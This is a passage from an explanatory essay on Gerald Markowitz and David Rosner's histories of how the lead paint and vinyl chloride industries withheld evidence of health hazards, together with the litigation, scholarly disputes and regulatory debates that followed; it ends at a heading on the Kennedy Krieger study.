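# Markowitz and Rosner's histories of concealment in the lead and vinyl chloride industries

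## The two historians, their sources and the promotion of lead paint

Gerald Markowitz, of John Jay College and the City University of New York, and David Rosner, of Columbia University, wrote history together for about four decades, mostly about diseases Americans got from their jobs and homes. Their *Deceit and Denial* (2002) describes how makers of white lead, a lead pigment used in house paint, went on promoting it while doctors reported children dying from it. It also describes how chemical companies kept quiet about vinyl chloride, the gas used to make the plastic PVC and a cause of liver cancer. *Lead Wars* (2013) is about the children who still live with old lead paint, and the research and lawsuits about them. The University of California Press page for *Deceit and Denial* quotes a *Lancet* reviewer who found in the book a strong case for precaution in regulating toxic hazards.

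Rosner died on 24 May 2026. He had come to Columbia in 1998, and in 2010 the National Academy of Medicine elected him, an honor few historians have received. In 2018 he co-founded ToxicDocs, a public archive of documents from lawsuits over toxic exposures. He was still working on court cases in the last weeks of his life, according to *Sad News*, the Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's notice of his death.

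### A roomful of paper

Companies do not usually open their files to historians, but a court can make them open those files to an opponent in a lawsuit. In the US, this happens during discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

In 1996 two lawyers from New York City's Law Department called the pair, as Rosner and Markowitz (2009) recount in *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians*. Families had sued the city because lead paint in public housing had harmed their children. The city had in turn sued the makers of lead pigment, arguing that they bore some of the responsibility. Seven years of litigation had filled a moderate-sized room with hundreds of thousands of pages, largely from the Lead Industries Association (LIA), the trade association of lead producers and makers of lead products. The lawyers knew the historians from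 a 1985 article on leaded gasoline, and they wanted to know what was in the room. The city retained them, two Columbia students helped sort the papers, and the affidavit that resulted grew into the first part of *Deceit and Denial*. (The vinyl chloride part came out of a separate archive in Louisiana.)

The papers are an excellent but one-sided source, because the party suing the industry both assembled them and hired the historians to read them. Before taking a case, Rosner and Markowitz required that there be no confidentiality agreements, no limits on publishing, and full access to the historical material produced in discovery. These terms help keep lawyers from showing historians only the favorable documents, but they don't help with papers that a company threw away or conversations that nobody wrote down.

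Lawyers kept asking Markowitz and Rosner for one document, or a handful, that would settle everything. The historians preferred to collect minutes, letters and advertisements until a pattern emerged. Bruce Lanphear, who worked with them in two lead paint cases and so is hardly neutral, compares this approach in *How Rosner and Markowitz Revealed the Hidden Architecture of Disease* (2026) to how epidemiologists interpret outbreaks.

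People who cite this history tend to conflate concealment, manufactured doubt and regulatory capture, which require different proof. Concealment means holding evidence of a hazard and keeping it from workers, customers or government, so proof must show what a company held and whom it failed to tell. Manufactured doubt means presenting a hazard as less certain than the evidence warrants in order to delay action, which a company can do even when every study is public. Regulatory capture is the process by which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Proof of capture has to come from the public body's own conduct, because lobbyists can overstate their success when they report to their employers.

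### Cribs, railings and foreign bans

The medical reports on lead paint start in Australia, where in 1904 J. Lockhart Gibson, a doctor in Queensland, traced children's poisoning to painted railings and walls. A year later he asked for a law against lead paint within children's reach. Rosner and Markowitz (2001) follow the later reports in *Lead*, an article adapted from their book for a litigation newsletter. In 1914 two Baltimore doctors, Henry Thomas and Kenneth Blackfan, described a boy of five who bit the white paint off his crib railing, went into convulsions and died. By 1926 Charles McKhann at Harvard had 17 cases and called lead poisoning "of relatively frequent occurrence in children".

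John Ross and Allan Brown, reporting on cases at a Toronto hospital between 1919 and 1933, put the lead in one square foot of ordinary house paint at 5.8 grams. One child had died after swallowing no more than two-thirds of a gram of lead. Rosner and Markowitz equate that amount with a chip two inches square from a single coat. By Ross and Brown's figure, it would take a patch about four inches square, or a two-inch chip with four coats, which old woodwork often had.

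Governments abroad restricted lead paint early, mostly to protect painters. France passed a law in 1909 to end the use of white lead in painting from 1914. In 1921 an International Labour Organization conference in Geneva, with 400 delegates from 40 countries, backed a ban on white lead for interior work, and bans or restrictions followed in Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Poland, Spain and elsewhere. To protect children, Queensland restricted lead paint in 1922 on verandahs and other outside surfaces they could reach. This chronology comes from Markowitz and Rosner's draft *Affidavit of Gerald E. Markowitz and David Rosner*, prepared for a different New York lawsuit. The draft still contains queries about dates and quotations, so the exact years may be wrong.

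An American paint executive who read about the French law would have learned that lead dust sickened workmen, but the danger from painted cribs was reported in medical journals. Still, some people in the trade had already considered the risk to people living in painted rooms. In 1904 Sherwin-Williams sent its sales agents a French report calling white lead "poisonous in a large degree" to workmen and to the inhabitants of a house. The company did not make white lead then and was disparaging a competitor's product. It opened its own white lead plant in 1910. In 1914 Henry Gardner, of the Paint Manufacturers' Association, warned in print about lead dust coming off the walls of schools and hospitals, though he wrongly believed that painters had largely stopped using white lead on such walls.

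This was all public, so for the years before 1928, concealment in lead paint can only mean that companies failed to tell customers something a diligent customer could have found in a medical library. That is still a serious failure, because parents do not read journals like the *Australian Medical Gazette*.

### What the LIA heard and what it told people

The lead companies founded the LIA in 1928, and Felix Wormser, its secretary until 1947, ran its response to bad news. On 20 November 1930 the *United States Daily*, a newspaper that covered government business, ran a front-page story about children poisoned by chewing paint from toys, cradles and woodwork. In it, a Public Health Service official explained that an amount of lead that caused only chronic poisoning in an older person could kill an infant. Three weeks later Wormser complained to the LIA's directors of "much undeserved publicity".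 He proposed to investigate "each alleged case" and to publish more about lead's usefulness. That board meeting is the best single piece of evidence for when the companies knew about the danger to children.

The LIA offered reassurance in public. It had written to makers of cribs and children's furniture that November to ask whether they used white lead, and eleven of the twelve that replied said they did not. Based on these replies, Wormser told McKhann and a colleague, Edward Vogt, that manufacturers had switched to other pigments, and the two doctors repeated the claim in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1933. Two years later, the Schoenhut toy company told the federal Children's Bureau that Macy's had returned a quarter of a 1932 order because the toys contained lead. Schoenhut had then asked its suppliers for lead-free paint, but only a few would promise it.

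So the assurance was careless at best. In November 1935 the LIA's executive committee authorized Wormser to help a Massachusetts official discourage the use of white lead on toys and children's furniture. That was responsible conduct, but it also means the committee knew that the toys were not yet free of lead.

Meanwhile, the member companies were advertising to children. National Lead, the biggest pigment maker, used the Dutch Boy, a small blond painter with a bucket, to sell its paint. In 1920 the company told readers of its trade magazine, "Do Not Forget the Children", since "Someday They May Be Customers". Markowitz and Rosner describe a coloring book from a few years later, *The Dutch Boy's Lead Party*, and advertisements recommending white lead for nurseries, one of which showed a baby smudging a freshly painted wall. In another National Lead book, from 1930, the Dutch Boy cheers up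 a gloomy playroom by painting the walls, furniture and rocking horse with white lead mixed with colors.

The contrast between private and public statements is sharpest at Sherwin-Williams. In 1917 the company recommended a lead-free paint for army helmets, telling the War Department that this would remove the danger of lead poisoning. In 1922 it suggested in its home painting manual that readers use its lead-based house paint to brighten up rocking horses and toy wagons.

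In *Cater to the Children* (2000), their article on the marketing of lead paint, Markowitz and Rosner hold the industry primarily responsible, more than the health officials who let it happen, because of the money it spent on calming public health worries from the 1920s to the early 1950s.

In spring 1931 Wormser went to Boston to see doctors whose work had brought lead "unfavorable publicity", and he told his board that the visit was worthwhile. In 1934, when the Massachusetts Department of Labor tried to regulate the use of white lead in painting buildings, he negotiated what he called "a satisfactory adjustment". He told the members he had done so because other states might have copied the rule and white lead was then the most important outlet for the metal.

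The LIA's papers show successful lobbying in Massachusetts, by the lobbyist's own account, but the evidence of regulatory capture there is thin. Manfred Bowditch, the state's occupational hygienist, became the LIA's director of health and safety in 1948, but a job offer fourteen years after the negotiation proves little about it. A state bulletin in November 1933 had plainly told people to keep lead paint off toys and cribs. No federal agency set limits on lead in household paint until the 1970s.

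The association did keep some information private. In April 1937 it held a meeting on lead poisoning for its member companies' doctors, asked them to make no public statement about it, and marked the transcript confidential. Joseph Aub, a Harvard researcher whose work the LIA funded, told them that young people were more susceptible to lead than older ones and that getting lead out of a child was almost impossible. The meeting was about factory workers, and Aub mentioned children only in passing. Withholding his remarks about them fits the definition of concealment better than anything else in the lead paint record.

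### From "Paint Eaters" to the ban

In 1943 two Boston researchers, Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord, reported that all but one of a group of children who seemed to have recovered from lead poisoning went on to fail at school. Until then doctors had mostly worried about convulsions and death, and had assumed that a child who survived was all right. *Time* ran a story on the study under the headline "Paint Eaters".

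Wormser wrote to Robert Kehoe, a University of Cincinnati toxicologist and the chief scientific defender of leaded gasoline. Wormser conceded that if Byers and Lord's article was correct, "we have indeed a most serious public health hazard", but he evidently hoped to hear that it was wrong. Kehoe answered that he was "disposed to agree" with Byers and Lord, and that he had seen serious mental retardation in children who had recovered. In June 1944 an official at Ethyl, the company that made the lead additive for gasoline, urged Wormser to stop stonewalling. Aub was more comforting, suggesting that children who chewed paint were subnormal to begin with.

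Wormser went with Aub. He opened a 1946 American Medical Association conference on lead poisoning with a talk, published as *Facts and Fallacies Concerning Exposure to Lead* (1947). The talk began with a newspaper photograph of women lying in a factory loft, captioned "Lead Fumes Victims". He told the meeting that white interior paint contained no lead. A doctor offered to show him a repainted crib in Baltimore that had poisoned three children. Kehoe told the conference that more children had suffered lead poisoning "than we would like to think about". National Lead continued to sell leaded paint for interior plaster and wallboard.

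Decades later, Byers recalled that the LIA had threatened to sue him for a million dollars and then offered to fund his research. Wormser called his own meeting with Byers "frank and friendly". Rosner and Markowitz report both versions, taking the account of the threat from the historian Christian Warren. They present no letter containing the threat, so the claim rests on Byers's memory.

By the 1950s the LIA had largely stopped denying that lead paint poisoned children and had begun to emphasize which families those children came from. In a 1956 letter to an Assistant Secretary of the Interior, a rank Wormser then held, Bowditch called himself "irritated" and "baffled" by articles on poisoned children and worried about "adverse publicity", according to ToxicDocs in *Lead Industry Points Finger at Race and Class*. The LIA took a similar line in public, presenting poisoning as a problem of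 poor and minority families to protect sales, as KCUR reported in *How the lead industry misled the public about its toxic problem* (2022).

The paint makers give a different account of the 1950s. The National Paint and Coatings Association's *statement by npca in response to the lawsuit filed* (2007) says that in 1954 its members and the American Academy of Pediatrics set a standard that "eliminated the use of lead in consumer house paints". But the standard, which the American Standards Association approved in February 1955, was voluntary and allowed lead up to 1 percent of the paint's weight. Also in 1954, New York City's health board proposed banning paint above that limit, but after the industry objected, it settled for a warning label without the word "poisonous". Heavily leaded paint became much less common in new homes but did not disappear. A survey that the US Department of Housing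 and Urban Development later published found at least one heavily leaded surface in 9 percent of homes built between 1960 and 1972, compared with 28 percent of homes built between 1951 and 1959.

National Lead was still spending heavily on the Dutch Boy in 1954. ToxicDocs' *The Power of the "Dutch Boy"* is right to warn against drawing too much from the company's advertising plan for that year alone, because companies dropped lead at different speeds.

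The law finally changed because public health workers and community activists screened children, found more lead poisoning than anyone had counted, and took the results to hearings. *Round and Round It Goes* traces this cycle. Congress barred lead paint from federally assisted construction in 1971. Two years later, a television spot from the Lead Industries Association (1973) warned parents that lead could kill or cause brain damage, and said that poor children "have an unnatural craving for non-food things". It told viewers to scrape peeling surfaces and sweep up, which creates lead dust. In 1978 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned household paint with more than 0.06 percent lead.

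### Could Wormser have meant it?

The papers establish a good deal about what Wormser heard and what he told people. In July 2005, as Rhode Island prepared its suit against the pigment makers for trial, a company lawyer pressed Rosner about what Wormser believed. This was in a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial.

The lawyer first pointed to minutes showing that in some years the LIA's annual meeting had discussed lead poisoning without mentioning children, and asked whether the industry might have thought then that the children's problem was over. The lawyer then asked whether Rosner had any evidence that Wormser was "other than sincere" in his view that the press exaggerated lead's toxicity. Rosner replied that it would be very odd if a man with all that information never suspected a problem, but he conceded, "whether he's sincere, I just don't know." He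 also had no letter from any doctor admitting to a change of mind after an LIA visit, only Wormser's claims to have changed several doctors' minds.

Rosner was right to concede the point, and doing so weakens the argument less than it seems to. Concealment depends on the evidence a person has, whatever he concludes from it, and Wormser had Kehoe's letter. Manufacturing doubt does require a purpose, but Wormser gave one in 1934, when he explained to the members why the Massachusetts rule had to be blocked. He may have convinced himself that the children were fine, which would change our judgment of his character but not the record of what he did.

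The lawyer's point about effects is harder to answer, since a trade association secretary has every reason to tell the people who pay him that his trip went well. But there is also evidence from at least one organization that the LIA lobbied. In 1930 the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company published a bulletin saying that chronic lead poisoning in infants was more common than people supposed. In 1933 its statistician, Louis Dublin, asked the Children's Bureau not to mention the company in anything it released on the subject. Dublin explained that the LIA had protested strongly and that "we wish to avoid any controversy with the lead people".

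### The charge of hindsight

Some historians think such criticism judges people in the past by later standards. Rosner and Markowitz describe an unnamed colleague telling a meeting of medical historians that the lead industry had done nothing wrong before the 1950s and that the problem of childhood lead poisoning was overblown. They write that he had at various times been a paid consultant to the tobacco, asbestos, soft drink and lead industries.

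Markowitz and Rosner do name the historian Peter English, who swore an affidavit in 1999 in New York City's suit. They cite it for the argument that the child was to blame, but do not say who hired him. The argument concerns pica, a craving for things that are not food. If only a few disturbed children ate paint, a manufacturer could reasonably have treated the danger as rare. Markowitz and Rosner answer by quoting the textbooks of the time. The 1940 edition of a standard work on children's diseases called it natural for children under two to put things in their mouths, and McKhann and Vogt had found in 1933 that most children who ate paint had no underlying abnormality.

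Philip Scranton, a historian of business and technology at Rutgers hired by lawyers for the asbestos industry, made the general argument in a 2002 deposition that knowledge comes in stages. Someone notices a problem, he said, and experts then argue over how bad it is, then how to measure it, then how to fix it. Each stage can take years. Rosner and Markowitz reply that on this view a company owes nobody a warning until "the bodies pile up". They also complain that industry's historians object to judging the past by present standards only when the judgment goes against industry.

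That last complaint is fair about paid witnesses, but it doesn't answer the objection, which has some merit for the early years. Frederick Hoffman, an insurance statistician, counted eight American children dead of lead poisoning in 1930. Warren's modern estimate is about 240 overlooked deaths a year, but an executive in 1930 could have known only of the eight. Yet a doctor had published a statement in 1924 that nobody suspected the true nature of many mild cases, and in 1930, the year the LIA's directors discussed the newspaper story, Metropolitan Life said that physicians often failed to recognize the condition. The excuse weakens every year after that. By the time Wormser spoke in 1946, he had read Kehoe's letter, and Kehoe, whose laboratory depended largely on industry money, was telling his contacts at Ethyl that Wormser was wrong about children.

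## Vinyl chloride and the attack on the historians' work

Chemical plants turn vinyl chloride into PVC for water pipes, flooring, credit cards and hospital drip bags. Workers mixed the gas with water and a catalyst in large kettles, and some of the gas leaked into the air they breathed. In the 1950s and 1960s manufacturers also used it as a propellant in hairspray. The plastics industry knew by then that the gas burned easily and that a heavy dose acted as an anesthetic. One cancer vinyl chloride causes, angiosarcoma of the liver, is so rare that as few as two dozen Americans get it in a year.

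Concealment is much easier to test in the vinyl chloride case than in the lead case, because the vinyl chloride companies got some of the worst laboratory results privately, before anyone had published them. Doctors had published the danger of lead paint long before the lead companies discussed it.

### The house in Lake Charles

The papers came from Billy Baggett Jr., a lawyer in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who represented a chemical worker's widow. He had sued thirty companies and the industry's trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association (MCA), for conspiring to hide the danger. The defendants sent him hundreds of thousands of documents in discovery, apparently expecting to overwhelm him. According to The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, Baggett neglected his other cases and still could not get this one to trial. His father turned to a bigger firm, which asked Markowitz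 and Rosner to find out whether the papers contained anything important or Baggett was just obsessed.

The historians found a run-down house with documents along every wall. They produced a 300-page timeline of what the MCA had known and done, which became the basis for several lawsuits and the second part of *Deceit and Denial*. The Nation dates the trip to 1993, but Rosner and Markowitz date it to about 1998. They also write that the worker had angiosarcoma, whereas the Center for Public Integrity's *Making a cancer cluster disappear* (2016), which accompanied the release of thousands of Baggett's papers, says it was brain cancer. The companies accept that vinyl chloride causes angiosarcoma but dispute that it causes brain cancer.

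### Five hundred parts per million

In 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, set its recommended workplace limit for vinyl chloride at 500 parts per million (ppm) of air, averaged over eight hours. The MCA used the same number in a 1954 safety sheet for PVC makers. It wrote that, apart from fire and explosion, the gas presented "no very serious risk in general handling".

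In May 1959 V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, wrote to his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich about experiments on rats and rabbits. He was confident that breathing 500 ppm of vinyl chloride for seven hours a day, five days a week, would produce "rather appreciable injury" over time. He asked Goodrich to keep the information confidential but to use it in its own plants.

Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride*, present the letter as early suppression of evidence. The letter does look bad, but they leave out that Dow's scientists then published the study in the industrial hygienists' own journal in October 1961, according to *Taylor v. American Chemistry Council* (2009). In that case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled on a suit by the family of Claude Taylor, a Monsanto PVC worker who died of liver cancer. In 1963 a Yale researcher, D. Lester, criticized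 Dow's study and defended 500 ppm. The hygienists' conference heard from both Lester and Rowe and sided with Lester.

Dow kept the liver damage from the public for about two and a half years. After that anyone could read about it, yet the conference did not lower its average limit until 1972, so concealment can't explain the decade-long delay.

The first sign of cancer was also public. Around the end of 1969 an Italian doctor, P. L. Viola, found tumors in rats that had breathed 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride for a year. He announced this at a cancer congress in Houston in May 1970 and published it in 1971. His dose was sixty times the workplace limit, so a company could argue that the result meant little for its workers.

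Cesare Maltoni, of the University of Bologna, was testing lower doses. The American companies heard about his work in late 1971 and got access to the data by signing secrecy agreements. Monsanto signed on 1 December 1972. According to Sass and colleagues, who rely on *Deceit and Denial*, the industry learned in late 1972 that Maltoni had found liver and kidney cancers in animals at 250 ppm, half the level then allowed for workers. Eight months later, in summer 1973, industry representatives met government officials and did not mention the finding.

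The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit gives a different date, finding that Monsanto learned of tumors at 250 ppm on 16 January 1974. The date matters because the silence in 1973 would have been innocent if nobody in the industry had known before then. But the judges were tracing one company's knowledge, and they also found that Monsanto had received minutes of a meeting between Maltoni and the MCA a year earlier, on 17 January 1973.

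The MCA's files also held a 1973 document that gave Markowitz and Rosner a chapter title. Its author worried that a legal memo "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" unless the companies published the information or at least gave it to the government. People don't usually write that about results they haven't heard, so the earlier date is more likely for the industry as a group, and the 1973 meeting is better proof of concealment than anything in the lead paint record. The secrecy agreements explain why the companies felt bound to keep quiet, but somebody at the MCA evidently saw that the government needed to know.

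The companies were also worried about hairspray. In a 1973 memo, a supervisor at one of them described the problem as "essentially unlimited liability to the entire US population".

The companies did not all behave alike. In its revised safety sheet of 1972, the MCA mentioned Viola's rat study but added that years of industrial experience had shown no cancer in humans. It kept the 500 ppm limit even though the hygienists had just cut theirs to 200. In February 1973 Dow mailed this sheet to its customers with a sticker giving the 200 ppm limit. Dow told them that it held its own plants to an average of 50 ppm, recommended that they do the same and offered to help.

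### Three deaths and a new limit

On 23 January 1974 Goodrich announced that three PVC workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma. Monsanto had heard about two such cases only a week before, so the deaths became public much faster than Maltoni's findings in animals. That year federal agencies asked for the recall of about a hundred aerosol products. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set an emergency limit of 50 ppm in April. In October it adopted a limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, to take effect in April 1975.

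Industry spokespeople predicted job losses and plant closures. Sass and colleagues report that nearly every American plant met the new limit in less than two years, mostly by containing the gas better and monitoring exposure, while sales kept growing fast. Monsanto did end PVC production at Taylor's plant in Massachusetts in August 1975, but the appeals court gives no reason for it, and one closure would not confirm the industry's prediction.

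In a document on ToxicDocs, Union Carbide concluded that it and the industry had "acted in a responsible manner", although quicker action might have brought the cancer findings out sooner.

Taylor's family lost their suit. Under Massachusetts law, a supplier need not warn a buyer who already knows the danger. Monsanto had its own toxicologists and sat on the MCA's committees, so the judges held that it knew as much as Dow, Goodrich and Union Carbide. The fraud claim failed because the MCA, not the suppliers, had published the safety sheet, and the family had not named the MCA in that claim. The court did not decide whether the sheet was misleading. It also rejected the conspiracy claim.

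The suppliers based their defense on Markowitz and Rosner's evidence that the companies shared what they knew. Yet supervisors at the plant where Taylor had worked since 1953 did not learn until early 1974 that the gas might cause cancer in people.

### The brain cancer dispute and the EPA

Brain and lung tumors are far more common than angiosarcoma, so linking them to vinyl chloride would expose the companies to many more claims. In 1979 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, listed the liver, brain, lungs and blood-forming system as targets of the gas.

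The industry then commissioned the British epidemiologist Richard Doll to review the evidence. He combined four studies and in 1988 reported 29 deaths from brain cancer where about 19.5 were expected, an excess he called "not statistically significant". This was narrowly correct, because on his figures the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of actual to expected deaths runs from about 0.99 to 2.13, which just includes 1, the ratio if there were no excess. He did not disclose in the article that the chemical association had paid for the review with a £12,000 donation to the Oxford college he had founded.

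In 1991 an epidemiologist named Wong and three colleagues, also funded by the association, counted 23 brain cancer deaths where 12.8 were expected, a significant excess. Two years later two of the four withdrew the conclusion, suggesting that doctors diagnosed brain cancer more reliably in chemical workers than in others. The *Houston Chronicle* reported in 1998 that Wong had published without the sponsor's permission and that the association's vinyl chloride panel had then worked for months to get a retraction. Wong denied any pressure. A follow-up in 2000 found a 42 percent excess, rising to 77 percent among the men who had worked longest.

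That last pattern is the best evidence for a real effect, because better diagnosis would not obviously be concentrated among the longest-serving men. But the follow-ups covered largely the same workforce, so they can't count as independent confirmations. In later evaluations, IARC retreated, naming two liver cancers as caused by vinyl chloride but finding no strong evidence that it causes brain cancer. The American Chemistry Council, as the MCA is now called, cites this change in its defense. In 2011 a court held that a plaintiff could not prove that vinyl chloride had caused brain cancer. *Junk Science Court Wrongly Holds Vinyl Chloride Can't Cause Cancer* (2011), a lawyer's article in Litigation and Trial, condemns the ruling. The brain cancer claim remains unproven, and the industry's handling of Wong's study is a poor reason to believe or disbelieve it.

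The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to take a position on these cancers when it reassessed vinyl chloride in 2000. It had been talking to the industry's panel since 1994 but did not invite information from the public until 1996. Industry-sponsored scientists offered computer models of how the gas reaches the liver, which implied that vinyl chloride was 80 or 150 times less potent than regulators had assumed. The EPA adapted one of the models and lowered its own estimate of the potency roughly tenfold. For people breathing one microgram of vinyl chloride per cubic meter of air throughout their lives, the estimated risk fell from 84 extra cancers per million people to 8.8. Regulators use such estimates to decide how much pollution to allow and how thoroughly to clean it up.

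The EPA's 1999 draft had included a threefold safety factor for cancers outside the liver, but the agency removed it after the manufacturers objected. The EPA also deleted a sentence about "suggestive" evidence for cancers of the brain, lung and blood-forming system at the manufacturers' request. Of the 19 outside reviewers, at least 7 worked for the chemical industry as employees or consultants, 4 came from government, and none represented unions or public interest groups.

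All of this comes from Sass and colleagues, who are not neutral. Jennifer Sass worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and David Wallinga for the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an advocacy organization. Barry Castleman was an environmental consultant who had supplied historical evidence for workers suing asbestos companies.

Still, the edits come closer to regulatory capture than anything in the Massachusetts lead paint story, because the agency itself made them, but they don't prove it. The EPA rejected the much lower estimates that the industry's models implied, and it had a scientific argument that a limit strict enough to protect the liver would protect other organs too. Even with the threefold factor, the new estimate would have been about 26 cases per million, less than a third of the old one, so most of the drop came from the liver model.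 Whether that model was good science is a separate question from who proposed it. In December 2024 the EPA selected vinyl chloride for a new risk evaluation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which should by law take about three years.

### Subpoenas for the reviewers

In 2001, PBS broadcast a documentary based on the Lake Charles papers. A vice president of the American Chemistry Council said afterward that what had happened forty years earlier was "no reflection" of the present industry. Markowitz and Rosner quote the remark in History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, which is about what the industry's lawyers did in 2004.

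Markowitz had agreed to testify for a former chemical worker with liver cancer who was suing more than twenty companies in federal court in Jackson, Mississippi. The companies' lawyers questioned Markowitz for over five days. They subpoenaed the book's two publishers for drafts and correspondence, and then five of its eight peer reviewers for questioning. *Peer Reviewers and Publishers of Scholarly Book Get Subpoenas in Lawsuit* (Guterman, 2004) quotes Goodrich's lawyer, Thomas Feher, calling the book "not valid research". The lawyers wanted to know whether the reviewers had checked its more than 1,200 footnotes, which reviewers for university presses don't normally do.

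One reviewer, the historian Blanche Wiesen Cook, called the questioning harassment. Another, the public health professor David Kotelchuck, thought it "perfectly reasonable" for the companies to talk to people who knew something about the evidence, though he mentioned that his subpoena had arrived at home at 11:45 at night. Kotelchuck has a point, since the companies were entitled to test a book that their opponent's witness relied on. But they had ample opportunity to do that in five days of questioning Markowitz, and scholars who expect a subpoena for reviewing a manuscript may well decline to review one.

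The companies also hired Philip Scranton, the Rutgers historian who had testified in asbestos litigation. In a 41-page report, he accused Markowitz of flagrantly violating the American Historical Association's professional standards, under headings that included misrepresentation, advocacy, inadequate documentation and ethics. He complained that the authors had suggested peer reviewers and knew who the reviewers were, which he thought had "subverted" confidential refereeing. He also objected that the book quoted selectively and used the word "industry" where it should have named individual companies.

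The peer review complaint is weak. University presses often ask authors to suggest reviewers. These publishers used eight reviewers instead of the usual two or three, and brought them together with the authors for two days to go through the manuscript. To defend their documentation, the historians pointed to their 81 pages of notes. They also put Scranton's report, their reply and the underlying papers online so that readers could check the quotations.

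Scranton's objection to the word "industry" was stronger, though it concerns a flaw in the history rather than a breach of ethics. *The Historians of Industry*, an AAUP article by Markowitz and Rosner, mocks the idea of listing up to twenty companies every time, and the two had also answered that the companies formed an association that claimed to speak for the industry. That defense is fair when the subject is the MCA's silence about Maltoni. It works less well for exposure limits, since a reader who knows only what "industry" recommended in early 1973 would not guess that Dow was telling its customers to aim for a tenth of the MCA's number.

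Roy Rosenzweig, the association's vice president for research, drew the same distinction. He told The Nation that he saw no violation of the standards, that the book represented "the highest standards of the history profession", and that Scranton should be embarrassed to present a disagreement over interpretation as an ethical charge. Rosenzweig was giving his own opinion to a sympathetic journalist, not a ruling by the association.

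The Mississippi court postponed the trial from February to September 2005. In their 2009 account of the affair, Rosner and Markowitz do not say how the case ended.

### Should historians testify at all?

Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who mostly defends companies, thinks that historians usually should not testify in court. He has argued this since 2003, and he repeated it in *David Rosner RIP* (2026), a hostile obituary on his blog, Tortini. He argues that lawyers can assemble a story from admissible documents themselves, and that historians like Rosner and Markowitz add blame and judgments of character and present them as expert opinion. He also complains that judges were slow to test historians' reliability as they test other experts'. He accepts that historians can sometimes help a jury.

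Schachtman's best example comes from a 2005 deposition in a case about silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. According to Tortini, a lawyer asked Markowitz whether anyone in the 1930s would have had to be "quite a knucklehead" not to know that silica could cause the disease, and Markowitz agreed. Schachtman thinks that if the point is that obvious, the jury doesn't need a professor to make it.

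Rosner and Markowitz became involved in silicosis cases after hearing that companies were winning by telling juries that nobody had heard of the disease. They say that defense lawyers try to break up the patterns that historians find across many documents. *Trials and Tribulations* (Rosner, 2009) describes an email from a recruiter seeking a historian for the defense in a lead paint case. The historian "need not be a subject matter expert" but had to communicate well with a jury.

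Some historians who testify share a little of Schachtman's unease. David Rothman of Columbia, who worked on a case about radiation experiments, stood by his own testimony but argued that a witness isn't doing history, because lawyers' questions are too narrow.

In *Roney et al v. Gencorp et al* (2009), a case over the death of a PVC worker, a federal judge in the Southern District of West Virginia reached a sensible compromise on Markowitz's testimony. Markowitz could explain who the associations were, which companies attended which meetings, what they did there and how exposure standards developed. He could not testify that the industry was "not forthright", guess at anyone's state of mind or interpret scientific studies. Eleven days earlier, the court had admitted evidence that the companies lobbied over exposure limits, but barred the plaintiff from arguing that they were liable for trying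 to defraud the government. Under these rules, a jury can hear most of what is in the 300-page timeline and must decide for itself how to characterize the industry's conduct.

### The case for precaution

*Deceit and Denial* raises the idea that companies should have to prove new chemicals safe before selling them. In "Reducing toxic risks," a 2003 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mary Graham complains that Markowitz and Rosner never quite commit to this. She writes that their only firm recommendation is better public access to industry's research. She also objects that they want more research on toxic substances but treat industry's calls for it as stalling, without explaining how a regulator should tell the difference.

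Graham values the histories but thinks villains and heroes dominate the book. She argues that competing companies had different interests, which regulators can exploit. Some plastics manufacturers, for example, wanted more work on safety standards than their trade association would support, and eventually formed a new association. She also stresses how slowly scientists came to understand the effects of low doses, and how expensive it is to test even one chemical.

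She is right that the authors left the policy question unfinished, but the vinyl chloride record supports precaution more strongly than it supports their recommendation of public access to research. Public access would have exposed Maltoni's results about a year earlier and Dow's about two and a half years earlier. It would not have lowered the limit in the 1960s, when Dow's results were already in print and the hygienists chose to believe Lester. Protecting workers in that decade would have required acting on disputed evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter in a collection on early warnings, covers the same history using papers from Maltoni's research center and from the two historians. It also warns that if governments compensate victims without requiring them to prove fault in court, they will need another way to get companies' files.

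## Lead paint left in homes: the Baltimore study and the lawsuits

The 1978 ban stopped companies from selling lead paint for homes, but it did nothing about the paint already on the walls. In 2013 some 30 million American homes still had it, according to Helen Epstein, who reviewed *Lead Wars* for The New York Review of Books. Old lead paint poisons children when it peels, when someone sands it, or when a painted window rubs against its frame and sheds dust. Abatement means removing or sealing the paint so that it can't reach people. In the poorer parts of Baltimore, full abatement could cost more than the house was worth. Landlords, taxpayers and the companies that had made the paint could each argue that someone else should pay.

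In 1990 the US Department of Health and Human Services drew up a plan to remove lead from the nation's homes over fifteen years for $33 billion. The planners estimated that doing nothing would cost about twice as much, counting special education, medical care and welfare for the children harmed. The lead industry, realtors, landlords and insurers opposed the plan, and the government soon shelved it. By Epstein's count, the federal government spent less than $2 billion on abatement over the next two decades.

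Markowitz and Rosner argue in *Lead Wars* that this refusal to pay changed what public health researchers thought was possible. Reformers of the early twentieth century had tackled bad housing and dirty water directly. By the 1980s, the Reagan administration was cutting federal programs, officials were weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, and the movements that had pressed for lead screening had faded. Researchers who cared about poisoned children shifted from asking how to remove the lead to asking how much a landlord could safely leave behind. Markowitz and Rosner call this "public health pragmatism". They plainly prefer the position of Herbert Needleman, who found that children with even modest amounts of lead in their bodies tended to have lower intelligence, and who wanted all the lead paint removed.

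Leif Fredrickson admires the book and has taught it several times, but in a 2018 review for H-Net he doubts part of this explanation. Baltimore made its most ambitious attempt at prevention in the 1950s, when no social movement was campaigning about lead. Environmental groups grew in the 1980s and helped win a full ban on leaded gasoline. He also points out that full abatement does well in cost-benefit analyses. If so, the popularity of such analyses can't be what stopped it. A more likely reason is that landlords and whichever agency had to find $33 billion would have paid for the work, while the savings would have gone to schools, health programs and the children themselves.

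### The Kennedy Krieger study

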